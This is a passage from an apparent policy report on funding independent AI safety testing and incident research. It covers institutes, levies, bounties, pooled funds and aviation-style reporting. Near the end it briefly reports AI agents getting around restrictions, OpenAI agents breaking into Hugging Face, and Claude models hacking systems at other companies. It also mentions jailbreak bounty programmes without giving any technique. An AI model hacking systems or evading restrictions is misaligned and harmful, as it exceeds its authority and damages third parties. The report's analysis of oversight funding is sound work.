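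Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model. AISI gets early access from companies that agree to give it. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) explains that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that asks developers for up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) adds that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets the European Commission demand access to a model for an evaluation and fine a developer that refuses. An institute without such a power has to consider, as METR and Transluce do, whether a developer will respond to a harsh report by withholding the next model.

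### When the government keeps the answer

A public payer doesn't need to exclude anyone from a finding, but it can still choose to. In *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, Hsiao (2026) relays an account that the administration told the US center to stop publishing its reports on leading models. In August, Congress began asking why, and by November ABC News was reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research.

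The testing rules are also secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August without releasing it. A nonprofit had sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials then declined to produce key ones.

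Officials may have good security reasons for keeping some findings secret, and they can still act on them, for instance by warning power companies about an attack. But when the government withholds a finding that taxpayers funded, it makes a public good excludable, and an insurer or a hospital has to do without the finding or pay someone else to repeat the test.

Public money also comes with political risk. The US center's director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that his successor resigned in July after three months, leaving NIST's director temporarily in charge. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Critics told ABC News that officials might soften findings to please the industry.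 Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money.

A permanent legal basis would help. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the center into law and authorise its funding. Congress would still have to provide the money each year. If a programme has a one-in-five chance of losing its budget in any year, it has about a one-in-three chance of lasting five years. A researcher with a job offer from a developer will take that risk into account.

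### Free riding between countries

Taxes solve free riding inside a country, but no government can tax another country's residents. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that countries may underinvest in safety because they can benefit from what others spend.

The economist Mancur Olson described an exception in 1965. He called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a public good to pay for it alone. Suppose the study's $40 million of public benefit is divided among countries in proportion to the size of their economies, and each government counts only its own share. The United States, with about a quarter of world output, gains $10 million and should pay for the $6 million study by itself. The UK, with about 3%, gains $1.2 million and should wait for the United States to fund it.

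The two institutes' budgets follow the opposite pattern, probably in part because the UK gets benefits it doesn't have to share, such as early access to models and government experts who understand them. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also presented the October package as a way for the country to lead the world in AI safety. The comparison may also understate American spending, because US intelligence agencies could be testing models with unpublished budgets.

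Countries that let others pay for testing also lose control over what gets tested. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines three joint tests by an international network of ten government institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for a 2025 test of AI agents and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. Like anyone else, Kenya can read the published results for free, but it may need another country's help to repeat the test on next year's models.

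Blomquist and colleagues add that a great power acting alone can make matters worse if it provokes others to race. Sharing safety research can also spread dangerous capabilities, so a government may have reasons for secrecy other than saving money.

### Crowding out

When a government starts paying for something, donors may stop. In *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986), Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian worked out when this happens. In their model, donors care about the total amount of a public good, not who pays for it.

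Suppose two donors each have $15 million to give. Each is happiest when its own spending on other causes equals everyone's combined spending on AI testing. If each gives $5 million to testing, the total is $10 million and each has $10 million left for other causes, so neither wants to change its gift.

Now the government taxes each donor $2 million and spends the $4 million on testing. Each donor has $13 million left and cuts its gift to $3 million. The total is still $10 million, because each donor treats the tax as part of its gift. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian proved that this holds generally, as long as the government taxes only donors and takes no more from each than that donor was giving.

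| Who pays the tax | Government spending | Gift from each donor | Total spent on testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tax | $0 | $5.0 million | $10.0 million |
| The donors, $2 million each | $4 million | $3.0 million | $10.0 million |
| People who give nothing | $4 million | $3.7 million | $11.3 million |
| The donors, $6 million each | $12 million | $0 | $12.0 million |

Most taxpayers have never given a dollar to AI testing, so the third row is the realistic one. In that case, government spending increases the total, but $4 million of tax adds only $1.3 million of testing. With nine such donors instead of two, it would add only $0.4 million.

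Many donors like to know that their own gift made a difference, so they don't treat paying tax as a perfect substitute for giving. In a 2011 study of more than 8,000 American charities, James Andreoni and Abigail Payne found that a government grant displaced private gifts worth about 75% of its value, mainly because charities with a grant put less effort into fundraising. METR could therefore take money from AISI and lose few of its other donors if it kept fundraising.

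Crowding out also does less harm when donors move the displaced money to other useful work. If a government takes over routine cyber tests and donors fund research into training methods instead, total spending on cyber tests may hardly rise, but the public gets research that nobody was paying for. The harm is greater if the donors leave the field and a new government then closes the testing programme.

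### Grants for tests that wear out

Donors and governments often pay by the project. AISI's Challenge Fund, for example, offers up to £200,000 per project from a total of £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. At AVERI's planned spending rate, £200,000 would fund one employee for about seven months. Project funding suits a study with a clear end, such as testing whether a new safeguard works, but it is a poor way to pay for a team that has to be ready whenever a developer releases a model.

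Tests also need constant replacement, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that new ones cost more as models improve, because fewer experts can write questions that the best models fail. Suppose a donor gives $2 million for 100 questions at $20,000 each, and half of the remaining useful questions stop working each year. After three years, only 12 or 13 are still useful. To keep 100 useful questions, the evaluator has to write 50 new ones a year. If the cost per question rises by 30% a year, those 50 cost $1.3 million in the first year and about $2.2 million in the third, so even a fixed yearly grant would fall behind.

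Gaps between grants are expensive too. At AVERI's rate, a team of ten costs about $390,000 a month, so a three-month gap costs almost $1.2 million. An evaluator without reserves has to lay off staff, and developers will readily hire them.

Donors can avoid much of this by giving unrestricted money for several years. They then have less control over how the evaluator uses it and can't easily withdraw if the work is bad, but this also protects the evaluator from a donor who dislikes its findings. Adan and colleagues similarly treat a grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but treat free credits as only partly under its control because the provider can take them away.

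### Prizes and bounties

Donors and governments can fund the search with a grant, or pay only for the finding with a prize or bounty. Either way, the finding doesn't have to stay secret, because the money comes from the funder.

Suppose it costs a researcher $50,000 to look for a certain kind of flaw, and half of all researchers have a 20% chance of finding it while the other half have no chance. Researchers know which group they belong to, but the donor doesn't. If the donor hands out grants at random, one in ten succeeds on average, so each finding costs $500,000. A $250,000 prize attracts only the capable researchers, since a 20% chance of winning it just covers their costs, and the donor pays half as much per finding.

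But a researcher who enters has to put up the $50,000 first and has an 80% chance of losing it. A cautious one will want a much larger prize, and one without savings can't enter. If several researchers enter and only the first to succeed gets paid, each one's odds are worse. Prizes therefore work best when the research costs little.

Looking for jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, fits this well. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a new safeguard at eight levels of difficulty. It offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight, and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on every level. Four people passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total.

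By Anthropic's estimate, participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, so it paid an average of roughly $15 an hour. At the $100 an hour that METR assumed for experts in its human baseline, the same time would have cost $370,000. Most participants were paid nothing, and many probably took part for fun or for their reputations. A funder offering a bounty can't count on such unpaid work for a dull task that takes months.

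The reward also goes only to people who find something wrong. Nobody earns $20,000 for showing that a safeguard holds, although 3,700 hours of mostly failed attacks are some evidence of its strength. And someone has to define success in advance, which is easy for a jailbreak but much harder for a question such as how much AI is speeding up a developer's research, or for a danger nobody has thought of.

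Developers run most of these programmes, and they don't have to publish the findings they pay for. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its model to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry, and required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement. Confidentiality is reasonable until the weakness is fixed. A donor or government that funded such a programme could require the developer to describe the weakness publicly after fixing it, so that rivals could check their own models.

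## Compulsory levies and pooled funds

Developers themselves benefit from safety research, so they could pay for it together instead of leaving it to donors and taxpayers. They could pay into a pooled fund and let a body that none of them controls decide how to spend it, but getting them all to pay is difficult.

### Why voluntary pools come apart

In the earlier $6 million example, each of the five developers gains $0.8 million if they all pay, but $2 million if it stays out while the other four pay. Those four still gain $0.5 million each, so they will probably keep paying. If a second developer leaves, the other three only break even, so any extra cost would end the pool.

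A pool of four developers can last if each member believes the study would collapse without its contribution. But all five developers would rather be the one that doesn't pay, and there is no rule for choosing which one that is. Each may refuse to join, hoping the others will give in first.

Pools last longer when members get something that outsiders don't. In 1865 a boiler explosion at a German brewery killed one person, and more than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces Germany's TÜV inspection bodies to that association. A boiler owner who didn't join presumably got neither the inspection nor the insurance, whereas anyone can use a published AI finding, whether or not they helped fund it.

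Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to set up a pool of their own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. Each company might then contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies in 2025. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would choose and pay the assessors and move them between companies after a set period.

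This would deal with the main problem of developer-pays, but no company would have to join. One with $100 billion of capital spending would save $50 million a year by staying out, and could still read whatever the fund published. Members would get a credible assessment of their own models, which some customers might value, but this would appeal least to the companies with the most to hide. The formula would also collect little from developers that rent their computing, because they have little capital spending.

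### Assurance contracts

An assurance contract is a pledge that binds only if enough other people make the same pledge. It removes one reason not to join, the fear of paying for a study that too few others support, but people may still be tempted to let others pay.

Suppose the contract binds when at least four of the five developers sign. A developer that expects exactly three others to sign should sign too, and gain $0.5 million instead of nothing. One that expects all four others to sign should stay out, and gain $2 million instead of $0.8 million. If they decide separately, and each signs with the same probability p, signing and staying out pay equally well when

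4p³(1 − p) × 0.5 + p⁴ × 0.8 = p⁴ × 2

The left side is the expected gain from signing, and the right side is the expected gain from staying out. The two are equal when p = 62.5%, and at that rate at least four developers sign only 38% of the time.

Requiring all five developers to sign works better in theory, because none of them can get the study without paying. But it gives each developer a veto. It also depends on a threat to cancel the study if one refuses, which the developers may not believe, because the other four would still gain by paying for the study themselves.

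In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a stronger version, the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser promises to pay everyone who signs if too few others do. Suppose the contract needs all five developers to sign, and the organiser offers each signer $100,000 if it fails. A developer that signs gains $800,000 if the others sign and $100,000 if they don't, while one that refuses gains nothing either way. Every developer should therefore sign, and the organiser never has to pay. The organiser could also charge each developer $1.25 million and keep the extra $250,000 in total as a reward for taking the risk.

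But the organiser has to know what the study is worth to each developer. If one of them values it at only $1 million, it will refuse to pay $1.25 million, and the organiser will owe the other four $400,000. Lowering the threshold to four again gives each developer a reason to hold out and let the other four pay. A contract for one study also doesn't support a permanent team, which would need new pledges every year. And developers won't pay for findings they would rather not have.

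### What a levy settles and what it leaves open

A levy is a compulsory charge on a particular group, such as frontier developers. Nobody can gain by staying out, so contributors don't drop out of the pool. A levy can also pay for research that the developers would never agree to fund. If the $6 million study were worth only $1 million to each of them, a levy of $1.2 million would leave each $0.2 million worse off. But the study is worth $40 million to the public, so society as a whole would still be $39 million better off.

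Someone still has to decide how much money a compulsory levy should collect. Payers will understate what the research is worth, while the body that spends the money has reason to overstate it. Someone also has to choose what to study, who does the work and who may publish the results. Older industries have made these choices in very different ways.

### Fees for overseeing auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American public companies, sets auditing standards and punishes misconduct. Congress created it in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The PCAOB charges an annual fee to public companies and to broker-dealers, which trade securities. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) explains that the fees may not total more than the PCAOB's recoverable expenses, and that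 the commission must approve both the budget and the fee every year.

The PCAOB's fee for 2026 was $306 million. Public companies owed $280.3 million and broker-dealers $25.7 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. The law splits the companies' share in proportion to market value, so a company with 1% of the total value would owe about $2.8 million. Companies that don't pay face legal action.

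This arrangement protects the PCAOB from the companies that pay, but not from the officials who approve its budget. The SEC cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, its fee by 18.4% and its chair's pay by 52%, according to the trade publication CFO Dive. SEC chair Paul Atkins called budget oversight "a crucial check" on the PCAOB and said the fee works as a tax on companies (King & Spalding, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget*, 2026). Automatic federal spending limits also made the PCAOB hold back $20.6 million in 2026, even though its money doesn't come from general taxes. Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026) reports that the board has approved a smaller budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent.

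AI proposals often use the PCAOB as a model. Its levy pays for checks on auditors' work, while companies still choose and pay their own auditors. An AI version would fund something like the backchecks in the Gujarat experiment. The law also bars the PCAOB from publishing its criticism of an audit firm's quality controls if the firm fixes the problem within a year.

### Fees for reviewing drugs

Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products. In the fiscal year that began in October 2026, a company pays $4,600,753 for each application that includes clinical data and half as much for one that doesn't. It also pays $416,857 a year for each approved product. These figures come from RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, which puts the programme's base revenue at about $1.5 billion before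 adjustments.

The FDA sets a revenue target and then calculates the fees needed to meet it. Annual product fees supply 80% of the money and application fees the other 20%, according to Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026). The agency divides the application share by the average number of paying applications over the past ten years, which is how the application fee could fall by 1.7% this year while base revenue rose by almost 6%. Relying mostly on annual fees keeps income steady when few companies apply, which would also suit an AI fund whose payers release models at irregular intervals.

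The fee pays FDA staff to examine the evidence, while the company still runs and pays for the clinical trials. An equivalent fee for AI would pay experts to review developers' own safety tests, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report, and would produce little new research.

Congress has to renew the programme every five years. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists September 2027 as the end of the current term. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over what the fees will fund, and the results go into a commitment letter. One long-standing goal is to decide on 90% of ordinary applications within ten months. For wholly new drugs, the ten months start after a 60-day filing period. Companies can't buy an approval through these negotiations, but they do help decide what the FDA works on. Until 2002, for example, the FDA couldn't spend the fees on monitoring drugs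 that were already on the market.

### Whether fee money makes regulators lenient

The fees made the FDA faster. The US Government Accountability Office found that the typical approval time for new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The effect on safety is harder to judge. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, but a 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues again found more problems among drugs approved just before deadlines.

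Even if deadlines did cause some bad approvals, the programme may have been worth it. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew at no more than 56,000 years. Neither result is evidence that the FDA favoured companies because they were paying. The deadlines would probably have had much the same effect if taxpayers had funded the reviews, but the industry would have had less say in setting them.

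Banking offers clearer evidence that funding a regulator through fees can weaken its oversight. American banks can often choose their regulator by changing their type of licence, and some regulators are funded by the fees those banks pay. Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela used points where the regulators' fee rates change to separate the effect of the fee from the effect of a bank's size, and found that higher fees led to more lenient regulation. Washington Mutual had supplied 12–15% of its regulator's revenue before it collapsed in 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history. A Senate investigation later criticised that regulator for failing to act on problems it knew about.

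Unlike a drug company, a bank in the United States can take its fee to another American regulator. The main danger therefore seems to be that the payer can switch. A levy can remove that danger only if developers can't choose who collects the money or who evaluates them.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has funded research on air pollution since 1980, with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers. The institute's *HEI Sponsors* lists 24 motor industry companies and describes the funding as typically balanced between the EPA and industry. Industry pays voluntarily, so HEI is a pooled fund without a levy.

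HEI's sponsors help set the broad priorities in a five-year plan, but they don't choose the studies. HigherGov, a database of government awards, describes the process in its record of HEI's latest EPA grant. One committee invites proposals, has outside scientists assess them and selects the best, subject to approval by an independent board. A separate committee reviews the finished work and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. HEI then publishes the study and commentary together for free.

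This separation helped when industry groups attacked two American studies that linked fine particles to early deaths. HEI, which car makers partly funded, commissioned a team led by Daniel Krewski to reanalyse the data. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the original results, which supported stricter pollution rules.

A government contribution also makes a voluntary pool easier to start. If a government paid half of the $6 million study, two developers could each pay $1.5 million to cover the rest and still gain $0.5 million. The study would happen, though the other three developers would still be free riding.

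The balance is hard to keep, however. EPA's grant for HEI's main air-pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.25 million, according to the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025*. EPA more than doubled its payments for a separate energy programme, to $5.1 million, so its total support rose slightly. The new EPA grant provides $3 million a year for five years. If industry contributions stay the same, they will make up well over half of the two sponsors' funding for the main programme.

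### Reviews at the firm's expense

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order an independent review of a financial firm it has concerns about, under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26* explains that either the FCA or the firm can appoint the reviewer, known as a skilled person, but the FCA always sets the scope and the firm always pays.

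The FCA uses this power sparingly. The FCA's *Number of Skilled Persons Reports commissioned in 2025/26 Q1* lists nine reviews for the first quarter of the year to March 2026, and its counts for the other three quarters bring the total to 30. The reviews are also fairly cheap. The FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026) gives a combined cost of £624,784 for the three insurance reviews that finished that year. The firms hired the reviewers for two of them, and the FCA hired the reviewer for the third.

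The regulator sends the whole bill for such a review to the firm that caused the concern, so no one can free ride and a careful firm pays nothing. But the regulator has to suspect a problem first, so the power is little use for discovering dangers that nobody has thought of. The results also usually stay confidential. In 2018 a parliamentary committee published a skilled person's report on how the Royal Bank of Scotland treated struggling businesses, because the FCA had released only a summary.

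| Model | Who pays | Who sets the amount | Who does the work | What the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCAOB | Public companies and broker-dealers | The PCAOB, with SEC approval | PCAOB inspectors | Most inspection findings, but not quality-control problems fixed within a year |
| PDUFA | Drug companies | Congress, after talks between the FDA and industry | FDA staff, using the companies' own trials | Mainly reviews of approved drugs |
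| HEI | EPA and industry | Each sponsor decides its own share | Researchers chosen by a committee | Full studies with commentary |
| Skilled-person review | The firm under review | Depends on the scope the FCA sets | A reviewer that the FCA or the firm appoints | Usually nothing |

For AI, the HEI model comes closest to paying for exploratory research, while the other three are better suited to checking particular companies. An AI version could keep HEI's committees but replace its voluntary contributions with a levy.

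### A separate fund administrator for AI

The most detailed proposal for AI is *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, from November 2026. An independent verification organization (IVO) is an outside body that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems. Under the proposal, a law would require companies to pay into a common fund in advance. One body would decide which evaluators qualify as IVOs, and a separately governed fund administrator would collect the money, assign the work and pay for it.

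An IVO would bid for a job by submitting a plan that lists the tests it wants to run and the access it needs. A committee would compare prices only after checking that the plans were good enough, so an IVO couldn't win by offering a superficial test at the lowest price. The company could object to an IVO that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't pick a replacement. The IVO would be paid as it completed each stage of work, with no bonus for a clean report or for finding more faults.

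The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

- Routine assessments of companies' systems.
- A protected reserve for repeat tests and incidents, which neither the payers nor the original evaluators could block.
- Grants for shared methods, training and new evaluators.
- Public reports on the combined findings.
- Administration and oversight.

The grants would do the most to address free riding, because they would pay for methods that everyone could use on equal terms. The reserve would make backchecks possible without raising new money. But the design includes no fee level or split between the accounts, and routine assessments could easily absorb most of the budget because they have deadlines, unlike exploratory research.

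The levy would pay for a full report, but only the company and the oversight body would receive it. Everyone else would see a short statement of the result and its limits, plus anonymous findings from many assessments. This would protect trade secrets, but it could leave rivals without the details of a flaw that their own models share, unless the administrator warned them privately.

The four people who wrote the proposal all work with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and evaluators would receive much of the money. But the proposal also places real limits on evaluators, including a ban on selling advice to the companies they assess.

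### Indemnity fees and quadratic financing

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a risk-based levy. Developers would pay the government a fee for each training run above a certain amount of computing, and the government would cover the cost of disasters too large for private insurance. For example, if experts estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a model would cause $1 trillion of harm, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $100 million. A developer that made its model safer would pay less.

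The government would estimate the risks by surveying experts, including the developers. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. Developers would still have a reason to understate the danger, so the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. Even honest estimates may be poor, because nobody has a good record of predicting AI disasters.

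Some of the fees would go back into safety research through quadratic financing, a matching method that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl set out in 2019. Developers choose which projects to support, and the government tops up their contributions until a project's total funding is

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ is the first developer's contribution and n is the number of contributors. If five developers each give $240,000 to the $6 million study, the formula gives it the full $6 million. They have paid $1.2 million between them, and the government adds $4.8 million. If one developer gives $1.2 million by itself, the study gets $1.2 million and no top-up.

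The formula offsets free riding by making each contribution add more to the project's funding when others also contribute. If five developers contribute equally, an extra dollar from one of them raises the funding by five dollars. Each developer therefore keeps giving until another dollar of research is worth only 20 cents to it. At that point, another dollar of research is worth a dollar to the five together, which is Samuelson's condition for the right amount of a public good.

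Suppose F million dollars of research is worth 2√F million dollars to each developer. Without matching, the five developers stop giving once total spending reaches $1 million, because another dollar would bring the giver less than a dollar. With matching, each gives $1 million and the government adds $20 million, bringing total spending to $25 million, the best amount for the five combined.

A pooled fund accounts only for the benefits to its contributors. Trout proposes first making developers responsible for the harm their systems cause, through liability and risk-based fees, so that research that protects the public also lowers developers' costs. If the fees are too low, developers will still contribute too little.

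Quadratic financing suits research into widely used training methods, since the top-up is largest when many developers value the same project. It works poorly for audits, because a test of one company's safeguards would attract few contributors, and developers would avoid contributing to projects likely to embarrass them all.

The method is also easy to cheat. A developer that secretly splits $1.2 million among five front organisations gets the whole $6 million for its favourite project. Two developers could also agree to support each other's projects to get the top-up. Trout recognises both dangers and calls for defences against them. With only a handful of contributors, regulators could easily check identities, but developers could also easily make secret deals.

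### Who pays under the new laws

American lawmakers have been quicker to create independent verification organisations (IVOs) than to fund them. California's SB 813, which passed in September 2026, lets evaluators apply to a state agency for IVO status but doesn't require developers to use an IVO, so these organisations will depend on voluntary customers. Connecticut's pilot programme gives companies a reason to volunteer, since a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. An Ohio bill would also create a voluntary licence.

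Two federal proposals from 2026 go further. The FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, proposes audits every six months by IVOs licensed by the government's AI testing center.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* surveys eight state and federal laws and bills, and lists no levy or pooled fund in any of them. If a law requires an assessment without funding it, the developer will most likely hire and pay the evaluator, as under the Illinois audit duty. Licensing would keep out the worst evaluators, but a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed one, much as banks could choose their regulator.

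The June draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This would reassure evaluators who fear being sued over honest mistakes, but it would also weaken one of the penalties that deter a developer-paid evaluator from softening its report. Immunity would be much safer if a fund administrator chose the evaluators.

### Small payers and large ones

A flat levy would fall hardest on small developers. Suppose a fund needs $102 million a year from 15 developers, of which five spend $50 billion each on AI and ten spend $500 million each. A flat levy would be $6.8 million each, or almost 1.4% of a small developer's spending and about 0.01% of a large one's. A levy of 0.04% on spending would raise the same amount by charging the large developers $20 million each and the small ones $200,000.

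The fund could exempt all ten small developers and lose only $2 million. The levy could apply only to spending above the exemption limit, so that developers don't face a sudden bill when they grow past it. The FDA adjusts some fees for company size. A small maker of generic drugs pays an annual fee of $192,729, a tenth of what a large one pays, and small device companies get 75% off most application fees.

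Exempting a small developer from the levy shouldn't exempt its models from testing. A small company's dangerous model can cost as much to test as a large company's, so the large developers would be paying for some of their rivals' assessments. They will object, but they benefit if the testing prevents an accident that would damage trust in the whole industry.

In the example, each large developer provides almost 20% of the fund's income, a bigger share than Washington Mutual provided to its regulator. The PCAOB spreads its fee over thousands of companies, so it can upset any one of them without risking much of its income. An AI fund couldn't spread its costs that widely, so it would need a rate fixed in law, payment in advance and enough reserves to survive a dispute with its largest payer. Even then, a developer could threaten to move its work to a country without a levy.

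Large developers can also influence what evaluators look for. *Key Institutional Considerations* describes a draft bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a risk that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. A fund built around that definition would have little reason to study smaller and more common harms.

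Finally, regulated companies can hire the people who know how the tests work. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from current and former PCAOB employees. KPMG used the lists to review and improve its paperwork before the inspectors arrived, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty. An AI fund with secret test questions would face the same risk, and its staff could probably earn much more at the companies they were testing.

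## Paying for incident research

An evaluator can plan and price a test in advance, but incidents are unplanned. The evidence is in logs, transcripts and the memories of the people on duty. It usually belongs to the company whose system failed, which often has the most to lose from sharing it. Most of the money spent on a dangerous-capability evaluation goes on producing evidence, whereas the hard parts of incident research are obtaining and interpreting evidence that already exists.

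### Why a developer keeps an incident to itself

It is often hard to learn much from a single incident report. If an agent gets around a restriction once, the cause may be a rare combination of circumstances or a training method that every developer uses. Researchers need similar cases from elsewhere to tell which.

Suppose five developers use a method with a hidden flaw, each has a 50% chance of an incident this year, and an analyst needs three reports to recognise the pattern. One developer has just had an incident and expects the others to report theirs. If it reports, the analyst needs two more reports from the other four developers and has a 69% chance of getting them. If it stays silent, the analyst needs three from those four, and the chance falls to 31%.

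If the analyst's warning is worth $10 million to each developer, reporting is worth about $3.8 million to this developer and about $19 million to all five combined. But if bad publicity from reporting would cost this developer $5 million, it will stay silent. Paying it $1.3 million would be enough to get it to report, but would also reward developers for having incidents. A confidential system that cut the cost of reporting to $1 million would give it reason to report without any payment.

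Confidentiality doesn't help if the developer never noticed the incident. A company that keeps poor logs has little to report, which is another form of strategic ignorance. METR documented dozens of cases of agents violating their developers' intentions, across all the major AI companies. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

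### When sharing makes firms spend less on protection

Companies that suffer computer break-ins face the same choice, and economists have studied it since the US government began encouraging industries to set up information-sharing centres in the late 1990s. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms that each choose how much to spend on security. The first firm minimises

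P(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁

where x₁ is its own spending, x₂ is the other firm's spending, and θ₂ (theta) is the fraction of its security information that the other firm shares. P is the chance of a break-in, which falls as either x₁ or θ₂x₂ rises, and L₁ is what a break-in would cost the first firm.

In the simplest case, a dollar's worth of shared information protects a firm as much as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose each firm would spend $3 million by itself, and an agreement requires both to share half of what they learn. Each then spends $2 million and gets the equivalent of $1 million from the other. Each saves $1 million, but break-ins are as likely as before.

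Sharing can also raise or lower security. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of a break-in is P = 1/((1 + x₁)(1 + θ₂x₂)). If a break-in costs $100 million and the firms share everything, each cuts its spending from $9 million to about $3.6 million, and the chance of a break-in still falls from 10% to 4.6%. In another example, a firm cuts its spending so much that its chance of a break-in rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. This can happen when each extra dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the one before, so that a small cut undoes a lot of protection.

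The firm is still better off in that example, because it saves more on security than it loses from the extra risk. But the calculation leaves out harm to anyone outside the two firms. If an AI developer relaxed its precautions because it was learning from rivals, the public would bear much of the added risk and get none of the saving.

Gordon and colleagues also show that such agreements are unlikely to hold without some further incentive. In the $3 million case, a firm that secretly plans to withhold information can't gain from surprise, because the model lets each firm see how much the other shares before it decides what to spend. It gains anyway:

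| What the firms do | Cost to firm A | Cost to firm B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both share half | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Only B shares half | $1.5 million | $3.0 million |
| Neither shares | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |

When firm A stops sharing, firm B has to spend more on its own security, and A gets half of what B learns from the extra spending. If both firms reason this way, neither shares. The paper's remedy is to charge each firm for the other's actual losses, minus the losses expected if both had shared and spent the right amounts. The charges would average out to zero, but someone would have to know how likely each break-in was, and nobody knows that for AI incidents.

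*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches a more hopeful result by including customers' reactions. In the model, a firm that shares information risks a leak that drives customers away. In 2003, for example, a British security company cut ties with CERT, a US reporting centre, accusing it of passing the company's reports of flaws to third parties. But customers also trust a firm more if they know it is learning from its rivals. If that effect exists, more sharing by one firm can lead the other to share more and spend more on security.

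Firms share information partly because it lets them charge more. Sharing makes the rival's product more attractive, so the rival raises its price, and the first firm can then raise its own. Customers therefore pay for some of the sharing through higher prices. Sharing is most profitable where products are close substitutes and price competition would otherwise be fierce. If sharing put customers off instead of reassuring them, neither firm would share anything.

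AI companies sell close substitutes, but their customers have little reason to reward them for reporting that strangers were harmed. Still, one disclosure in 2026 did lead a rival to investigate its own models. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its Claude models had hacked systems at three other companies.

### What aviation pays for reports

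In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had a close call on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and the airline warned only its own pilots. That December, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on the same approach, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists both events in the history of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which takes confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

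The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Wiles writes in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* that the FAA then asked NASA to act as a third party, because it recognised that people wouldn't trust a system run by the agency that could punish them. The FAA says it funds the system and NASA administers it, though NASA's briefing shows both agencies contributing money.

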